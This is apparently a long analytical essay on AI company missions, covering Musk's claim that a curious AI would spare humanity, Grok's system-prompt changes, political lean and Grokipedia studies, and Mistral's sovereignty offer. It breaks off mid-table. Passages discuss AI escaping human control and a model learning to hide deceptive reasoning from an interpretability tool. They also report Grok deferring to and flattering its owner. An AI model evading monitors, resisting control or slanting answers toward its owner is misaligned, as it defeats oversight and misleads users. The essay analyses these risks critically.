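A medical trial shows why curiosity and kindness can conflict. A doctor has a new drug and 1,000 patients. If she gives it to a share *p* of them and nothing to the rest, the amount she learns about its effect is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). She learns the most when she treats half. If she treats 90%, she learns just over a third as much, and if she treats everyone, she has no one to compare them with.

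| Share of patients treated | *p*(1 − *p*) | Untreated patients |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 500 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 100 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A decent doctor stops the trial once the drug clearly works and gives it to all the patients, but a doctor who was only curious would leave 500 people ill to see what happens after five years, and then twenty. Alexander imagines an AI running the world like this, with half of humanity flourishing and the other half suffering as a control group. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* adds that, judging by their fiction, people seem to find conflict more absorbing than harmony. An AI with the same tastes might leave poverty alone to see what it drives people to do, or stop ageing for a few people and study the resulting elite.

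Musk would want to be there to see what happens even if AI proves bad for humanity, Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*. Musk thus unintentionally showed that a curious observer may find a disaster worth watching. He would much rather things went well, but that preference comes from something other than curiosity.

His own examples of a happy outcome also depend on more than curiosity. When Patel observed that people try to understand the universe without expanding the territory of chimpanzees, Musk replied that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them. This is true, and it is some evidence that a more intelligent species can spare a less intelligent one. But the reserves exist because some people cared what happened to the animals. People have also cleared much of the forest where chimpanzees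 lived, and for decades they used chimpanzees in medical experiments, largely out of curiosity about human diseases.

When Zanny Minton Beddoes interviewed Elon Musk for The Economist, she reminded him that he had once feared people would be pet Labradors at best. "Labradors are pretty happy creatures," Musk replied. A well-loved Labrador does have a good life, but that life depends on its owner's affection, and the owner decides where it lives and whether it may have puppies.

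Patel asked if protected zones were the best that people could hope for. Musk said he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would tell it, "that's your daddy". He was joking, at least in part. But if Grok ought to look after people because they made it, Musk is relying on gratitude or family feeling, which the curiosity argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

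### Knowing the truth and caring about people

Musk wants Grok to be *truth-seeking*, which for xAI means pursuing what is objectively true from evidence and logic. He argues that nobody can understand the universe while deluded about it, and that a rocket designed on false beliefs will blow up. He is right, but seeking the truth does little to determine what purposes an AI should serve.

Patel pointed out that physicists had made real discoveries for Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. They sought the truth successfully, but few people would have wanted them to become more powerful. Musk answered that scientists who can't escape a system will do physics within it, citing the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said had only wanted to go to the moon. Even if that was true, von Braun's rockets fell on London and Antwerp. As Patel was suggesting, an engineer's love of truth protects nobody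 if he cares only about rockets and will build them for whoever is in charge.

The philosopher David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers move from saying what *is* to saying what *ought* to be without explaining the step. A toxicologist and a poisoner can agree exactly on how much arsenic kills a man and still want different things, and learning more about arsenic won't resolve that difference.

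An AI could know what is right and still not do it, just as people can. Musk's defenders could argue that there are moral truths, as many philosophers believe, and that an AI which sought the truth hard enough would find them. Even then, the AI would need to want to do what is right, which is the moral goal Musk hoped to avoid programming.

Musk has another argument for truth that doesn't depend on curiosity. He thinks that forcing an AI to say things it doesn't believe could make it "go insane and do terrible things", and he cites the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The ship's computer, HAL, has orders to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith and to keep its nature secret from them, so it decides to kill them and bring their bodies there. Musk concludes that nobody should make an AI lie. The argument has some merit, because people can oversee an honest AI more easily than a deceptive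 one. But an AI could seek the truth and still hide it from people, as a spy does.

Mowshowitz reads the film differently, arguing that HAL gave its makers what they had asked for rather than what they wanted. On that reading, "understand the universe" is the sort of instruction that should worry people.

### Making an AI curious

The argument so far assumes that the AI has the goal Musk intends. Alexander doubts that anyone knows how to give an AI a particular goal. Developers shape an AI's behaviour largely through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards some actions and penalises others. An AI might explore lost Mayan cities, send probes to Neptune's moons and pass every test of curiosity its makers can think of, but they still couldn't tell which of many possible goals it had learned. Perhaps it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which it could achieve most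 easily by emptying the solar system so that there was nothing left to locate. Or perhaps it is curious only about things that already exist, and would forbid people to have children because new people would complicate what it is studying.

A precise definition of curiosity might make matters worse. One obvious candidate is to measure how interesting something is by its information in bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to specify it. English is very predictable, so each letter carries only about one bit, and a page of 2,000 characters holds roughly 2,000 bits. A page of the same length typed by a monkey, with each character chosen at random from 26 letters and a space, would hold about 9,500. An AI that measured interest this way would rate the monkey's page almost five times as interesting as a page of Tolstoy, and it might eventually try to replace people with noise, as Alexander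 fears.

*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* explains why no simple formula is likely to work. A boy who loves dinosaurs may find his history homework boring, though both contain truths. Most people care more about what Arthur told Bob about Charlie than about how carbon atoms bond. What people find interesting depends on the rest of what they value, so building an AI that shares their curiosity is about as hard as building one that shares their idea of good. If the post is right, Musk's plan doesn't avoid the question of whose morality an AI should have, because someone must still choose whose curiosity it should share.

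Musk told Patel that training would increasingly test an AI's designs against the physical world, because physics is "the one thing you can't fool". Patel answered that an AI could be right about physics and still fool people about what it had done. An AI that designs a rocket engine nobody else understands has to make the engine work, but it can lie about what else the engine does. Musk conceded that people want more from AI than working technology. He proposed a sort of debugger that would trace a mistake or a deception to its origin inside the model, and he praised Anthropic's progress on this.

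Such a tool would be valuable whatever goal a company chose. Mowshowitz suspects that Musk would also use it in training, which is risky. If developers penalise every deceptive thought that the debugger detects, the AI may learn to think deceptively in ways that escape detection.

Yudkowsky and Soares think Musk's plan had "already publicly misfired" by 2025, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The episode shows that xAI couldn't reliably get the behaviour it intended from a system much simpler than a superintelligence, though it doesn't show what goals a superintelligence would have. Other developers have had embarrassments too, and Alexander stresses that the basic problem is no worse for xAI than for anyone else.

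### When nobody is in control

In August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and Musk addressed Cursor's staff. He reportedly said that AI models were sure to become too advanced for humanity to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build the technology before other companies did. The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* first reported the meeting, and Gizmodo's *Not ‘Used to Losing’* says that report relied on five anonymous insiders.

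Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it matters who builds the AI first if nobody will be able to control it. Musk's answer is the curiosity argument. Parents can't control a grown child either, but how they raised the child still matters. If people will lose control of AI whatever they do, its values at that moment may be the last thing they get to choose.

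This is the only case in which anybody needs the argument, because people who kept control of an AI could tell it to leave them alone, whether or not they were interesting. Musk had publicly expressed much the same view before the Cursor meeting. He told Patel that it would be "foolish to assume" people could control something a million times as intelligent as they are, and he told The Economist that people were unlikely to be in charge in ten years. The first half of the anonymous report is therefore easy to believe.

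The second half, that SpaceX must get there first, needs more support. It follows only if the first such AI settles the future for everyone and Musk's goal for it is better than his rivals'. But in the Economist interview he called Anthropic the current leader and said that everyone he had met there seemed well-intentioned. In May his company had agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until 2029, though either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. The deal makes much more sense as a way to earn $15 billion a year from spare capacity than as a move in a race to decide the values of the last AI that people will ever shape.

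xAI had a less dramatic reason for existing in 2023, when one of its first engineers, Kyle Kosic, said that "the biggest danger of AI is monopolization by a couple of entities". That is a case for having more competitors. It doesn't require xAI to win.

Racing also leaves less time in which people can still correct a mistake. Alexander's best objection to the whole plan is that Musk could order an obedient AI to be curious and say "Stop!" if it began dissecting people, but he couldn't stop an AI built from the start with curiosity as its highest goal. If there were a 30% chance that the goal was subtly wrong, and a year of testing under human control would expose nine in ten such mistakes, that year would cut the risk to 3%. Musk could reply that nobody will ever be able to make a superintelligence obey, and he may be right in the long run, but the year of testing would come before then.

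Patel is more sympathetic to giving up control. He told Musk that if people kept 99% of the control over far more intelligent beings, they would be "asking for a coup", and that a civilisation in which many kinds of intelligence get along might be more stable. This is a reasonable hope, but it requires those intelligences to respect one another, which curiosity alone doesn't make them do.

The other option is not to build superintelligence. Mowshowitz quotes Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, who replied to Musk that people can still call for an international ban on it. In 2023 Musk said that he would press pause if he could, and he signed a public call for a six-month pause on some AI development. But in July 2026 he told The Economist that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. Two months later he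 expressed support for Amodei's proposal of a coordinated slowdown.

Minton Beddoes also asked about Musk's earlier estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. He said that in the long run the universe will die anyway, so "it really is all about the journey". At 10%, the expected loss is 800 million lives, and most of those people would presumably have wanted to live longer. A plan for what to do if control is lost can be worth having, but it doesn't justify building AI that might escape control. Musk's case for going ahead rests almost entirely on his belief that nobody can stop AI development.

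### xAI and the four questions

Musk's statements differ on whom xAI serves. The beneficiary is humanity in the prospectus, consciousness in the merger announcement, and nobody in particular in the original mission. Even on the most generous reading, the safety argument is that AI would protect humanity because it is worth observing. Keeping a few million people in a reserve might be enough for that, so the argument doesn't imply that each person would be protected.

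For now, Grok's principal is whoever uses it, including the businesses and governments that buy access. In the long run, Musk expects the AI to follow its own goals. Zuckerberg allows for something similar in the share of Meta's compute that he would give to self-improving AI, but he wants to keep that share small.

SpaceX sets the limits today, and Musk controls SpaceX. In a Verge report that Mowshowitz quotes, a former employee said that safety was "a dead org at xAI". Musk replied that xAI had no separate safety department because "everyone's job is safety". He does want some outside checks, and in an interview covered by Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models*, he proposed that leading developers test one another's models for a week or two before release and alert the government only if a company ignored a danger. He compared this to the film industry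 rating its own films.

Competitors have the skill to test each other's models and a strong motive to find faults. By Musk's account, Amazon warned the White House about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. But competitors also have a motive to exaggerate a rival's faults, or to be lenient with each other so that nobody's launch is delayed. And a week of tests is much better at showing whether a model can hack into a bank than whether its curiosity is the kind that leaves people alone.

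Musk expects abundance to settle most conflicts between people who want incompatible things. He told The Economist that anyone will be able to have anything they can think of, and that money won't matter in 2036. If robots can build everyone a house, people will quarrel less about houses. But two parents who each want sole custody of their daughter can't both have it, and neither can two countries that claim the same island. Somebody will have to decide such cases. If Musk is right that AI will be in charge by then, the AI will decide them, and his argument gives it no reason to decide fairly.

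## What truth-seeking has meant in Grok

Musk hopes that curiosity will make a future superintelligence spare humanity, which nobody can test yet. xAI's other stated aim, truth-seeking, is easier to check because Grok already answers questions in public. SpaceX told investors that about 117 million people a month used Grok's features in early 2026. SpaceX's prospectus defines truth-seeking as "the active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality".

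### Four meanings of truth-seeking

Hardly anyone would argue with that definition, but in a chatbot it could mean at least four things:

1. Its statements are accurate.
2. Its confidence is calibrated, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence turn out to be true.
3. It is candid, meaning that it says what it holds to be true. (A language model may not have beliefs as people do. In practice, candour means giving the answer that its own knowledge and reasoning support, and not a different one to please somebody.)
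4. It is politically neutral, meaning that it applies the same standards to every party.

Suppose a town had 50 burglaries in 2024 and 60 in 2025. A user asks a chatbot whether the town has become less safe, and it replies, "Definitely. Burglaries rose 20% under the Republican mayor."

The figure is accurate, but "definitely" is much too confident. With numbers this small, a rise of ten or more would happen by chance in about one year in six. To check whether the chatbot is neutral, someone would have to ask about an identical town with a Democratic mayor and see whether the reply still mentioned the party. Candour is even harder to check. If the same model replies without its developer's instructions that the rise is probably noise, the instructions have steered it away from the answer it would otherwise give.

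Accuracy and neutrality can also seem to conflict, because when the evidence supports one party's claim, an accurate answer will please that party. *Don't Change My View* (2025) quotes instructions in which xAI asks Grok 4 for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on subjective political questions, as if accuracy and neutrality always went together. The same instruction lets Grok ignore a user who demands a partisan reply. On such questions, xAI puts its idea of the truth above the user's wishes, the reverse of what Zuckerberg promises.

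### How a developer shapes an answer

A model first learns from an enormous amount of text, and Musk blames this text for many of the answers he dislikes. In a July 2025 post reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he complained that the internet contains a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and much less right-wing nonsense. A developer can filter the text or give some of it more weight, but retraining a large model is slow and expensive.

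People then rate the model's answers, and further training teaches the model to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. If the raters prefer answers that sound confident, the model will learn to sound confident, whether or not it is right.

The quickest tool is the *system prompt*, the instructions that the developer places before whatever the user types. Editing it takes minutes and does not change the model's weights. So two people who ask the same model the same question an hour apart may get replies written under different instructions.

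Finally, Grok can search the web and X while answering. SpaceX believes that access to X improves Grok's truth-seeking by supplying fresh information and diverse viewpoints. It certainly helps with recent events, such as last night's election results. But X gets about 350 million posts a day, and the number of people repeating a claim is poor evidence that it is true. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one in July 2025, it searched the internet and picked up a viral joke in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". To fix this, xAI instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

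### The instructions and their changes

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after two embarrassments. In February 2025 Grok briefly censored political answers, which an xAI engineer blamed on an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. In May, Grok started telling people on X about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else, as *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. xAI's statement, quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, said that someone had altered the prompt at about 3:15 in the morning to direct a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said the change had bypassed its review process, and it promised additional checks.

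xAI then put the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* noted that they described Grok as "extremely skeptical". This openness is a real point in the company's favour. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), xAI and Anthropic get credit for publishing prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta get none.

Publication also let outsiders follow how often xAI changed its mind that summer.

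| Date in 2025 | Change to the instructions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Unauthorised order to give a set response on a political topic | Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated replies |
| By 6 July | Permission to be "politically incorrect" | Grok praised Hitler on 8 July, and xAI withdrew the prompt |
| 11 July | Order not to "blindly trust" sources such as the mainstream media | Answers moved further to the right |
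| 15 July | Return of an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers | xAI also told Grok 4 not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs |

After the July episode, xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the company blamed outdated code for making Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X's users. Its engineers looked for the cause with *ablations*, removing parts of the system one at a time to see which removal stopped the problem. They concluded that three lines in Grok's instructions were responsible, which Willison (2025) reproduced. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others were directions to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human", keeping things engaging.

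None of these lines instructed Grok to state anything false. But according to xAI, they led Grok to set aside its core values to make its replies engaging, and to reinforce any hatred already in a thread. An instruction to seek the truth is weak protection if the same prompt also calls for engaging replies.

Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history. He suggested that the company publish each new prompt automatically, since its manual process clearly wasn't working.

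### Looking up the owner's opinion

Days later, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving an opinion. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". For another user, Grok looked up its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

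Grok's response depended heavily on the question's wording. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it ran several searches, ignored the one-word limit and produced a table comparing the arguments. Grok also didn't consult Musk's views on every question. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* noted that it left him out when choosing the best type of mango, and in tests by the news agency AFP, carried by SpaceDaily, it didn't cite him in most cases.

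Willison found no instruction to consult Musk and thought the behaviour was probably unintended. He guessed that Grok "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so when asked for its opinion, it looks for his. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July and added the line "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" to Grok's system prompt.

Grok had apparently inferred, without being told, that it should adopt Musk's views, which is in some ways more worrying than a secret order would be. Outsiders can find an order in a published prompt, and the company can delete it. The one-word answer also lacked candour, because a user who didn't open the reasoning would have taken Musk's opinion for Grok's.

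In November 2025 Grok's deference to Musk turned into flattery, and *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2* described Grok as a "Musk worshipping" chatbot. Swapping the name in a question, as in tests of a chatbot's neutrality about mayors, would help identify the problem. Lavish praise for any well-known executive would mean that Grok is gullible, while lavish praise only for Musk would mean that it is biased.

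### How far Grok leans

The *New York Times* ran a more systematic test in 2025, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. Keeping the questions the same while changing the prompt is a good way to isolate the prompt's effect.

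By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The instructions clearly changed the answers, but not precisely. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*, said that Grok still criticised Musk and his positions every day.

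Some of the changes to Grok followed Musk's complaints. When Grok gave misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to fix the answer by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, one of his long-standing concerns (WUSF, 2025). He also objected to Grok's answer that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly". Under the July prompt, its answer was that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016.

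Those two statements about violence can both be true, since one side could commit more attacks while the other kills more people. A well-calibrated answer would give both counts and explain how researchers decide which attacks are political. The change instead replaced a claim that one side liked with one that the other side liked.

Musk can reply, with some justification, that he was correcting a bias Grok started with. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that researchers have consistently found most leading models to be left of centre. A version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without the public instructions gave answers much like those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder calls these answers more neutral, but if the usual finding is right, they may lean slightly left. A push to the right could then bring Grok closer to the middle.

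It is unclear whether Grok ended up there. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* reports that some evaluations place Grok in the left-leaning majority of models, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. These results may not conflict, because the answers to those 41 questions changed so much within weeks. A study of Grok's politics therefore has to specify the version, prompt and date.

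### Accuracy and admitting ignorance

Grok does better on questions with settled answers. SpaceX says Grok reached the frontier on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written and checked by experts, within two years of its first release, faster than other leading developers' models. Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index of ability, according to iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026). A model has to get many facts right to score that well.

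But a high general score doesn't show that a model is calibrated. The benchmark AA-Omniscience measures a model's *hallucination rate*, which is the share of questions it can't answer correctly on which it gives a confident wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model. They were only four points apart on a general index, but GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% and GLM-5.2 had a rate of 28%. Grok 4.6's tie with GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore good evidence that it knows a lot, but almost no evidence about whether it recognises what it doesn't know.

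Calibration matters especially on X, where people use Grok to check each other's claims. X already had Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and X displays the ones that people who usually disagree both find helpful. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Volunteers had written no notes on 84.4% of them. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds, and there were about 30 Grok answers for every post with a displayed note. *Asking Grok* (2026) found a similarly small overlap between Grok and Community Notes in a larger set of 69,157 posts.

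Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which Community Notes can't. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes verifying posts in the first of these samples, but X displayed none of them because its software excludes notes of that type. A quick "yes" may be as useful as a correction to someone wondering whether a frightening video is genuine.

Speed and coverage are advantages, but they don't show that the answers were right. Grok's mistakes may also be more alike than those of thousands of volunteers. A single bad line in the system prompt can affect every answer until somebody notices, as the events of May and July 2025 showed.

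### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, as an alternative to Wikipedia. Musk promised it would aim for "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". Triedman and Mantzarlis collected 883,858 of its articles within days for *What did Elon change?* (2025). They found 56% carried a notice saying the content came from Wikipedia, and these were nearly the same as the originals. The other articles differed much more from Wikipedia's.

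Grokipedia's sources were worse than Wikipedia's by most of the study's measures. Sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally reliable made up 7.7% of Grokipedia's citations, compared with 12.7% of Wikipedia's. About 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one source that those editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site Infowars 34 times.

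Judging Grokipedia by the standards of Wikipedia's editors is a little unfair, because Musk's complaint is that those editors are biased. (Triedman also works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, a business connected with Wikipedia, though not on this research.) But ratings from outside Wikipedia also favoured Wikipedia, with 27.4% of its citations going to higher-quality sites, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's. One result favoured Grokipedia, which had 19 academic sites among its 100 most cited, compared with Wikipedia's two.

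Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025), in *Epistemic Substitution*, reached a different conclusion about academic sources. They compared 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts, using text from September 2026, and had an AI model sort nearly 600,000 citations by type. Academic work made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia's share of user-generated material, such as personal blogs and social media posts, was almost five times Wikipedia's.

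Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. Wikipedia often cites scholarly books through Google Books links, which count as a general website if a study classifies the site, but as academic if it classifies the book. The newer study is better on this point. It doesn't measure whether the articles are true, and a government report or a specialist's blog can be right where a newspaper is wrong. Still, readers who want to check a claim have fewer citations to consult in Grokipedia, which gives about 22 per 1,000 words, compared with 34 in Wikipedia.

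Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, looked for political slant in the biographies of 1,614 American politicians. A language model estimated, sentence by sentence, how likely the author was to support conservatives or liberals, and they used the difference between those probabilities to calculate each biography's "lean". Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a bill restricting abortion. Grokipedia begins the same sentence by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", which the model rated as almost certainly written by a conservative.

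Grokipedia's biographies leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans but only 53% of Democrats. This gap no longer looks like favouritism towards Republicans once one takes account of how each politician votes. Political scientists score members of Congress from about −1, the most liberal, to +1, the most conservative. Koch and Posztos estimate that the lean shifts by 0.067 + 0.227*x* from Wikipedia to Grokipedia, where *x* is this score and a positive result means a shift to the right.

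| Politician's voting score | Estimated shift in lean |
|---|---|
| −0.6 (very liberal) | −0.07 |
| −0.3 (liberal) | 0.00 |
| 0 (centre of the scale) | +0.07 |
| +0.5 (conservative) | +0.18 |

So the most liberal politicians move left and conservatives move right, perhaps because Grok writes about each politician as their supporters would. Many Democrats score near −0.3, where the formula predicts no change. Politicians at the centre of the scale also move right, so there is some overall tilt to the right, but it is smaller than it appears in the raw comparison between the parties.

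Koch and Posztos also checked whether Musk's money made a difference by comparing 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similarly contested races where it hadn't. The first group's shift was only 0.016 larger, which could easily be chance. This is fairly good evidence that nobody at xAI was improving the biographies of Musk's candidates, though a sample of 58 could miss a small effect. The study's main weakness is that its model can't distinguish taking a side from describing one. DeWine is a longstanding opponent of abortion, so the phrase may be accurate and still slant the sentence.

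The pursuit of truth was not relentless either. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found no sign that any article had changed between 24 April and early August 2026. Readers can suggest corrections, but only Grok can approve them, and 13,002 suggestions were waiting. One was to add that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June, which Grokipedia's article on SpaceX, its parent company, still didn't mention.

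Before the freeze Grok had accepted 76.5% of factual suggestions, often within minutes, so the system had worked reasonably well for people with corrections to offer. They had no one to appeal to when it stopped. The errors can also travel, because other companies' AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March. (They had cited Wikipedia about 25 million times.)

### Who decides what is true

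Every developer chooses what its chatbot will treat as true, though OpenAI and Google make these choices with less publicity. xAI is unusual in how directly one man, Musk, can make them. He has complained in public about particular answers, and xAI has changed them, sometimes within days. He may be right in some of these cases. But scientists don't settle a disputed result by asking the laboratory's owner, and a process that starts from Musk's objections will tend to correct the errors that annoy him and leave the ones he likes.

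A company that wanted to show otherwise could publish evidence for each change to the prompt and invite critics to challenge it. It could also keep a fixed set of factual questions that people with different politics had agreed on in advance, and publish how each new prompt affected the results. Either step would take little effort, and Musk could still make changes that the evidence supported.

Very little obliges xAI to do this. It has reportedly dropped its status as a public benefit corporation. That status carries only a modest duty, and the directors would still have had to decide what it meant for Grok. But dropping it removed one of the few formal grounds for holding xAI to a purpose beyond its owners' interests.

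Musk has almost complete control of the parent company. According to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, he held 84.3% of the votes before the share sale in June 2026 and expected to hold about 83.6% after it. Even if every other shareholder thought his instructions were making Grok less truthful, they could not elect a board to overrule him.

Outside pressure is stronger because customers can leave and governments can impose penalties. Businesses that want a dull and dependable model can buy the version of Grok without the public instructions. SpaceX warns investors that regulation could force it to change its AI products and X or cost it users. It also discloses the risks of Grok's "spicy" features, which allow more provocative material than most rivals do. These warnings help protect the company if investors later sue over losses, but they don't help people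 Grok has misinformed or limit Musk's control over its instructions.

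## Mistral and the companies that promise independence to nations and firms

A business that dislikes xAI's instructions to Grok can buy a version without them, but xAI still holds the model and can change it or stop selling it. Mistral, a French company, promises to let customers hold the model themselves. It sometimes describes this as frontier AI for everyone and sometimes as control over AI for Europe, its governments and its firms. An open model can serve both aims, but they differ in who is meant to benefit.

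### From open models to a European champion

In its launch statement, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), Mistral said its mission was to "spearhead the revolution of open models" and build an alternative to an "emerging AI oligopoly". It wanted developers to set a model's limits and tone themselves, and it expected public institutions to check open models for flaws. The statement doesn't mention Europe, but the founders already had it in mind. According to the investment research profile Mistral AI, chief executive Arthur Mensch told an interviewer three months later that the mission was to create "a European champion with a global vocation".

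Mistral's mission today is AI "open to all", and it aims its business at enterprises and governments. Its *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands* now says the founders saw the need for "a European leader".

Mistral put more emphasis on national independence from 2025. That June it launched Mistral Compute, which rents out computing power to what it calls "sovereigns, companies, and research institutions". In May 2026 Mensch warned the French National Assembly that Europe had about two years to build its own AI infrastructure or risk becoming a "vassal state" (Nolan, 2026, *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*). He said it would be "irreparable" if France's armed forces came to depend on foreign models.

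In practice, Mistral sells independence from American and Chinese suppliers to any organisation that wants it, not only to European ones. About 40% of its revenue comes from the United States and other places outside Europe. Its technology chief, Timothée Lacroix, said "the goal is to be a global company" and that customers see a European firm as "more neutral" (Gerut, 2026, *‘Getting control where we can’*). One customer is HTX, a Singaporean government agency that develops security technology, for which a French supplier is as foreign as an American one. Individuals can still download the models, but Mistral now hardly mentions them when it argues for independence.

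### What a customer controls

Anthropic suspended access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days from 12 June 2026, according to Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026). The US Commerce Department had cut off foreign access to Mythos, which European firms and governments wanted to use to find flaws in their own software. Mensch told Nolan that this was "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about".

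How well a customer could withstand such an order depends on who holds the model's weights, who stores the data, who owns the computers, which governments can give orders to each of them, and whose staff know how to keep the system running. For a Mistral customer, the answers vary a great deal with where it runs the model.

| Layer | Customer's own machines | Mistral's computers | A US cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
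| Weights | Customer holds a copy, under Mistral's licence | Mistral | Cloud company |
| Data | Customer | Mistral, within its contract | Cloud company, within its contract |
| Hardware | Customer, using US chips | Mistral, using US chips | Cloud company |
| Law | Customer's own country | France and the EU | The United States, plus the country where the servers are |
| Staff | Customer's | Mistral's | Cloud company's |

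The first arrangement gives the customer by far the most control. Neither Mistral nor a foreign government can switch off a model that runs on a hospital's own on-site servers. According to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), most customers already run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments.

Customers who use Mistral's computers can choose to have their data processed in Europe or the United States, though some of it may go to subcontractors elsewhere. The terms quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* let the company use customers' data to run and repair its products and sometimes to train its models.

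Amazon and Microsoft also offer Mistral's models, according to TestingCatalog's *Mistral AI released Mistral 3 Large and Ministral 3 under Apache 2.0*. Buying through an American company is convenient, but customers give up much of the legal protection, because a 2018 law, the CLOUD Act, lets American authorities demand data that such a company controls even if the servers are in Frankfurt. Unlike Anthropic's customers, these customers can still download one of Mistral's open models and run it somewhere else.

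All three arrangements depend on American chips. Mistral's data centre in Essonne, near Paris, uses 18,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute*. Lacroix said of such chips, "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe," and described Mistral's aim as "getting control where we can". This dependence is less urgent than relying on a model that someone else runs, which could be cut off in an afternoon. If the United States stopped exporting chips, those already in Essonne would keep working, so Europe would have years to respond.

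Control also costs money. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the compressed version of Large 4, Mistral's largest model, needs four of Nvidia's advanced B200 or B300 chips. On Mistral's servers, customers pay $0.70 per million tokens sent and $2.10 per million received, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). An agency that sends 36 billion tokens a year and receives 12 billion would pay about $50,000. If running its own machine cost $300,000 a year, including electricity and engineers, independence would cost an extra $250,000 a year. At a 10% annual risk of losing access, that is worth paying only if a cut-off would cost the agency more than $2.5 million, which might easily be true for a group of hospitals but probably not for a museum.

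*Mistral-Chef* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, defines sovereignty as the ability to decide and measures it by what it would cost to leave a supplier. It argues that a company in Cologne depends on someone else's model whether that model comes from Paris or San Francisco, although the legal framework differs. It advises teams to write software that isn't tied to one supplier and to choose a replacement model in advance. This is good advice, but in a real cut-off, everyone with a replacement model would be trying to rent chips at the same time.

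### Licences, owners and soldiers

Mistral has released many open models but has changed its terms several times.

| Date | Model | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Open | Apache 2.0, free for any use |
| 2024 | Several models | Open | No commercial use |
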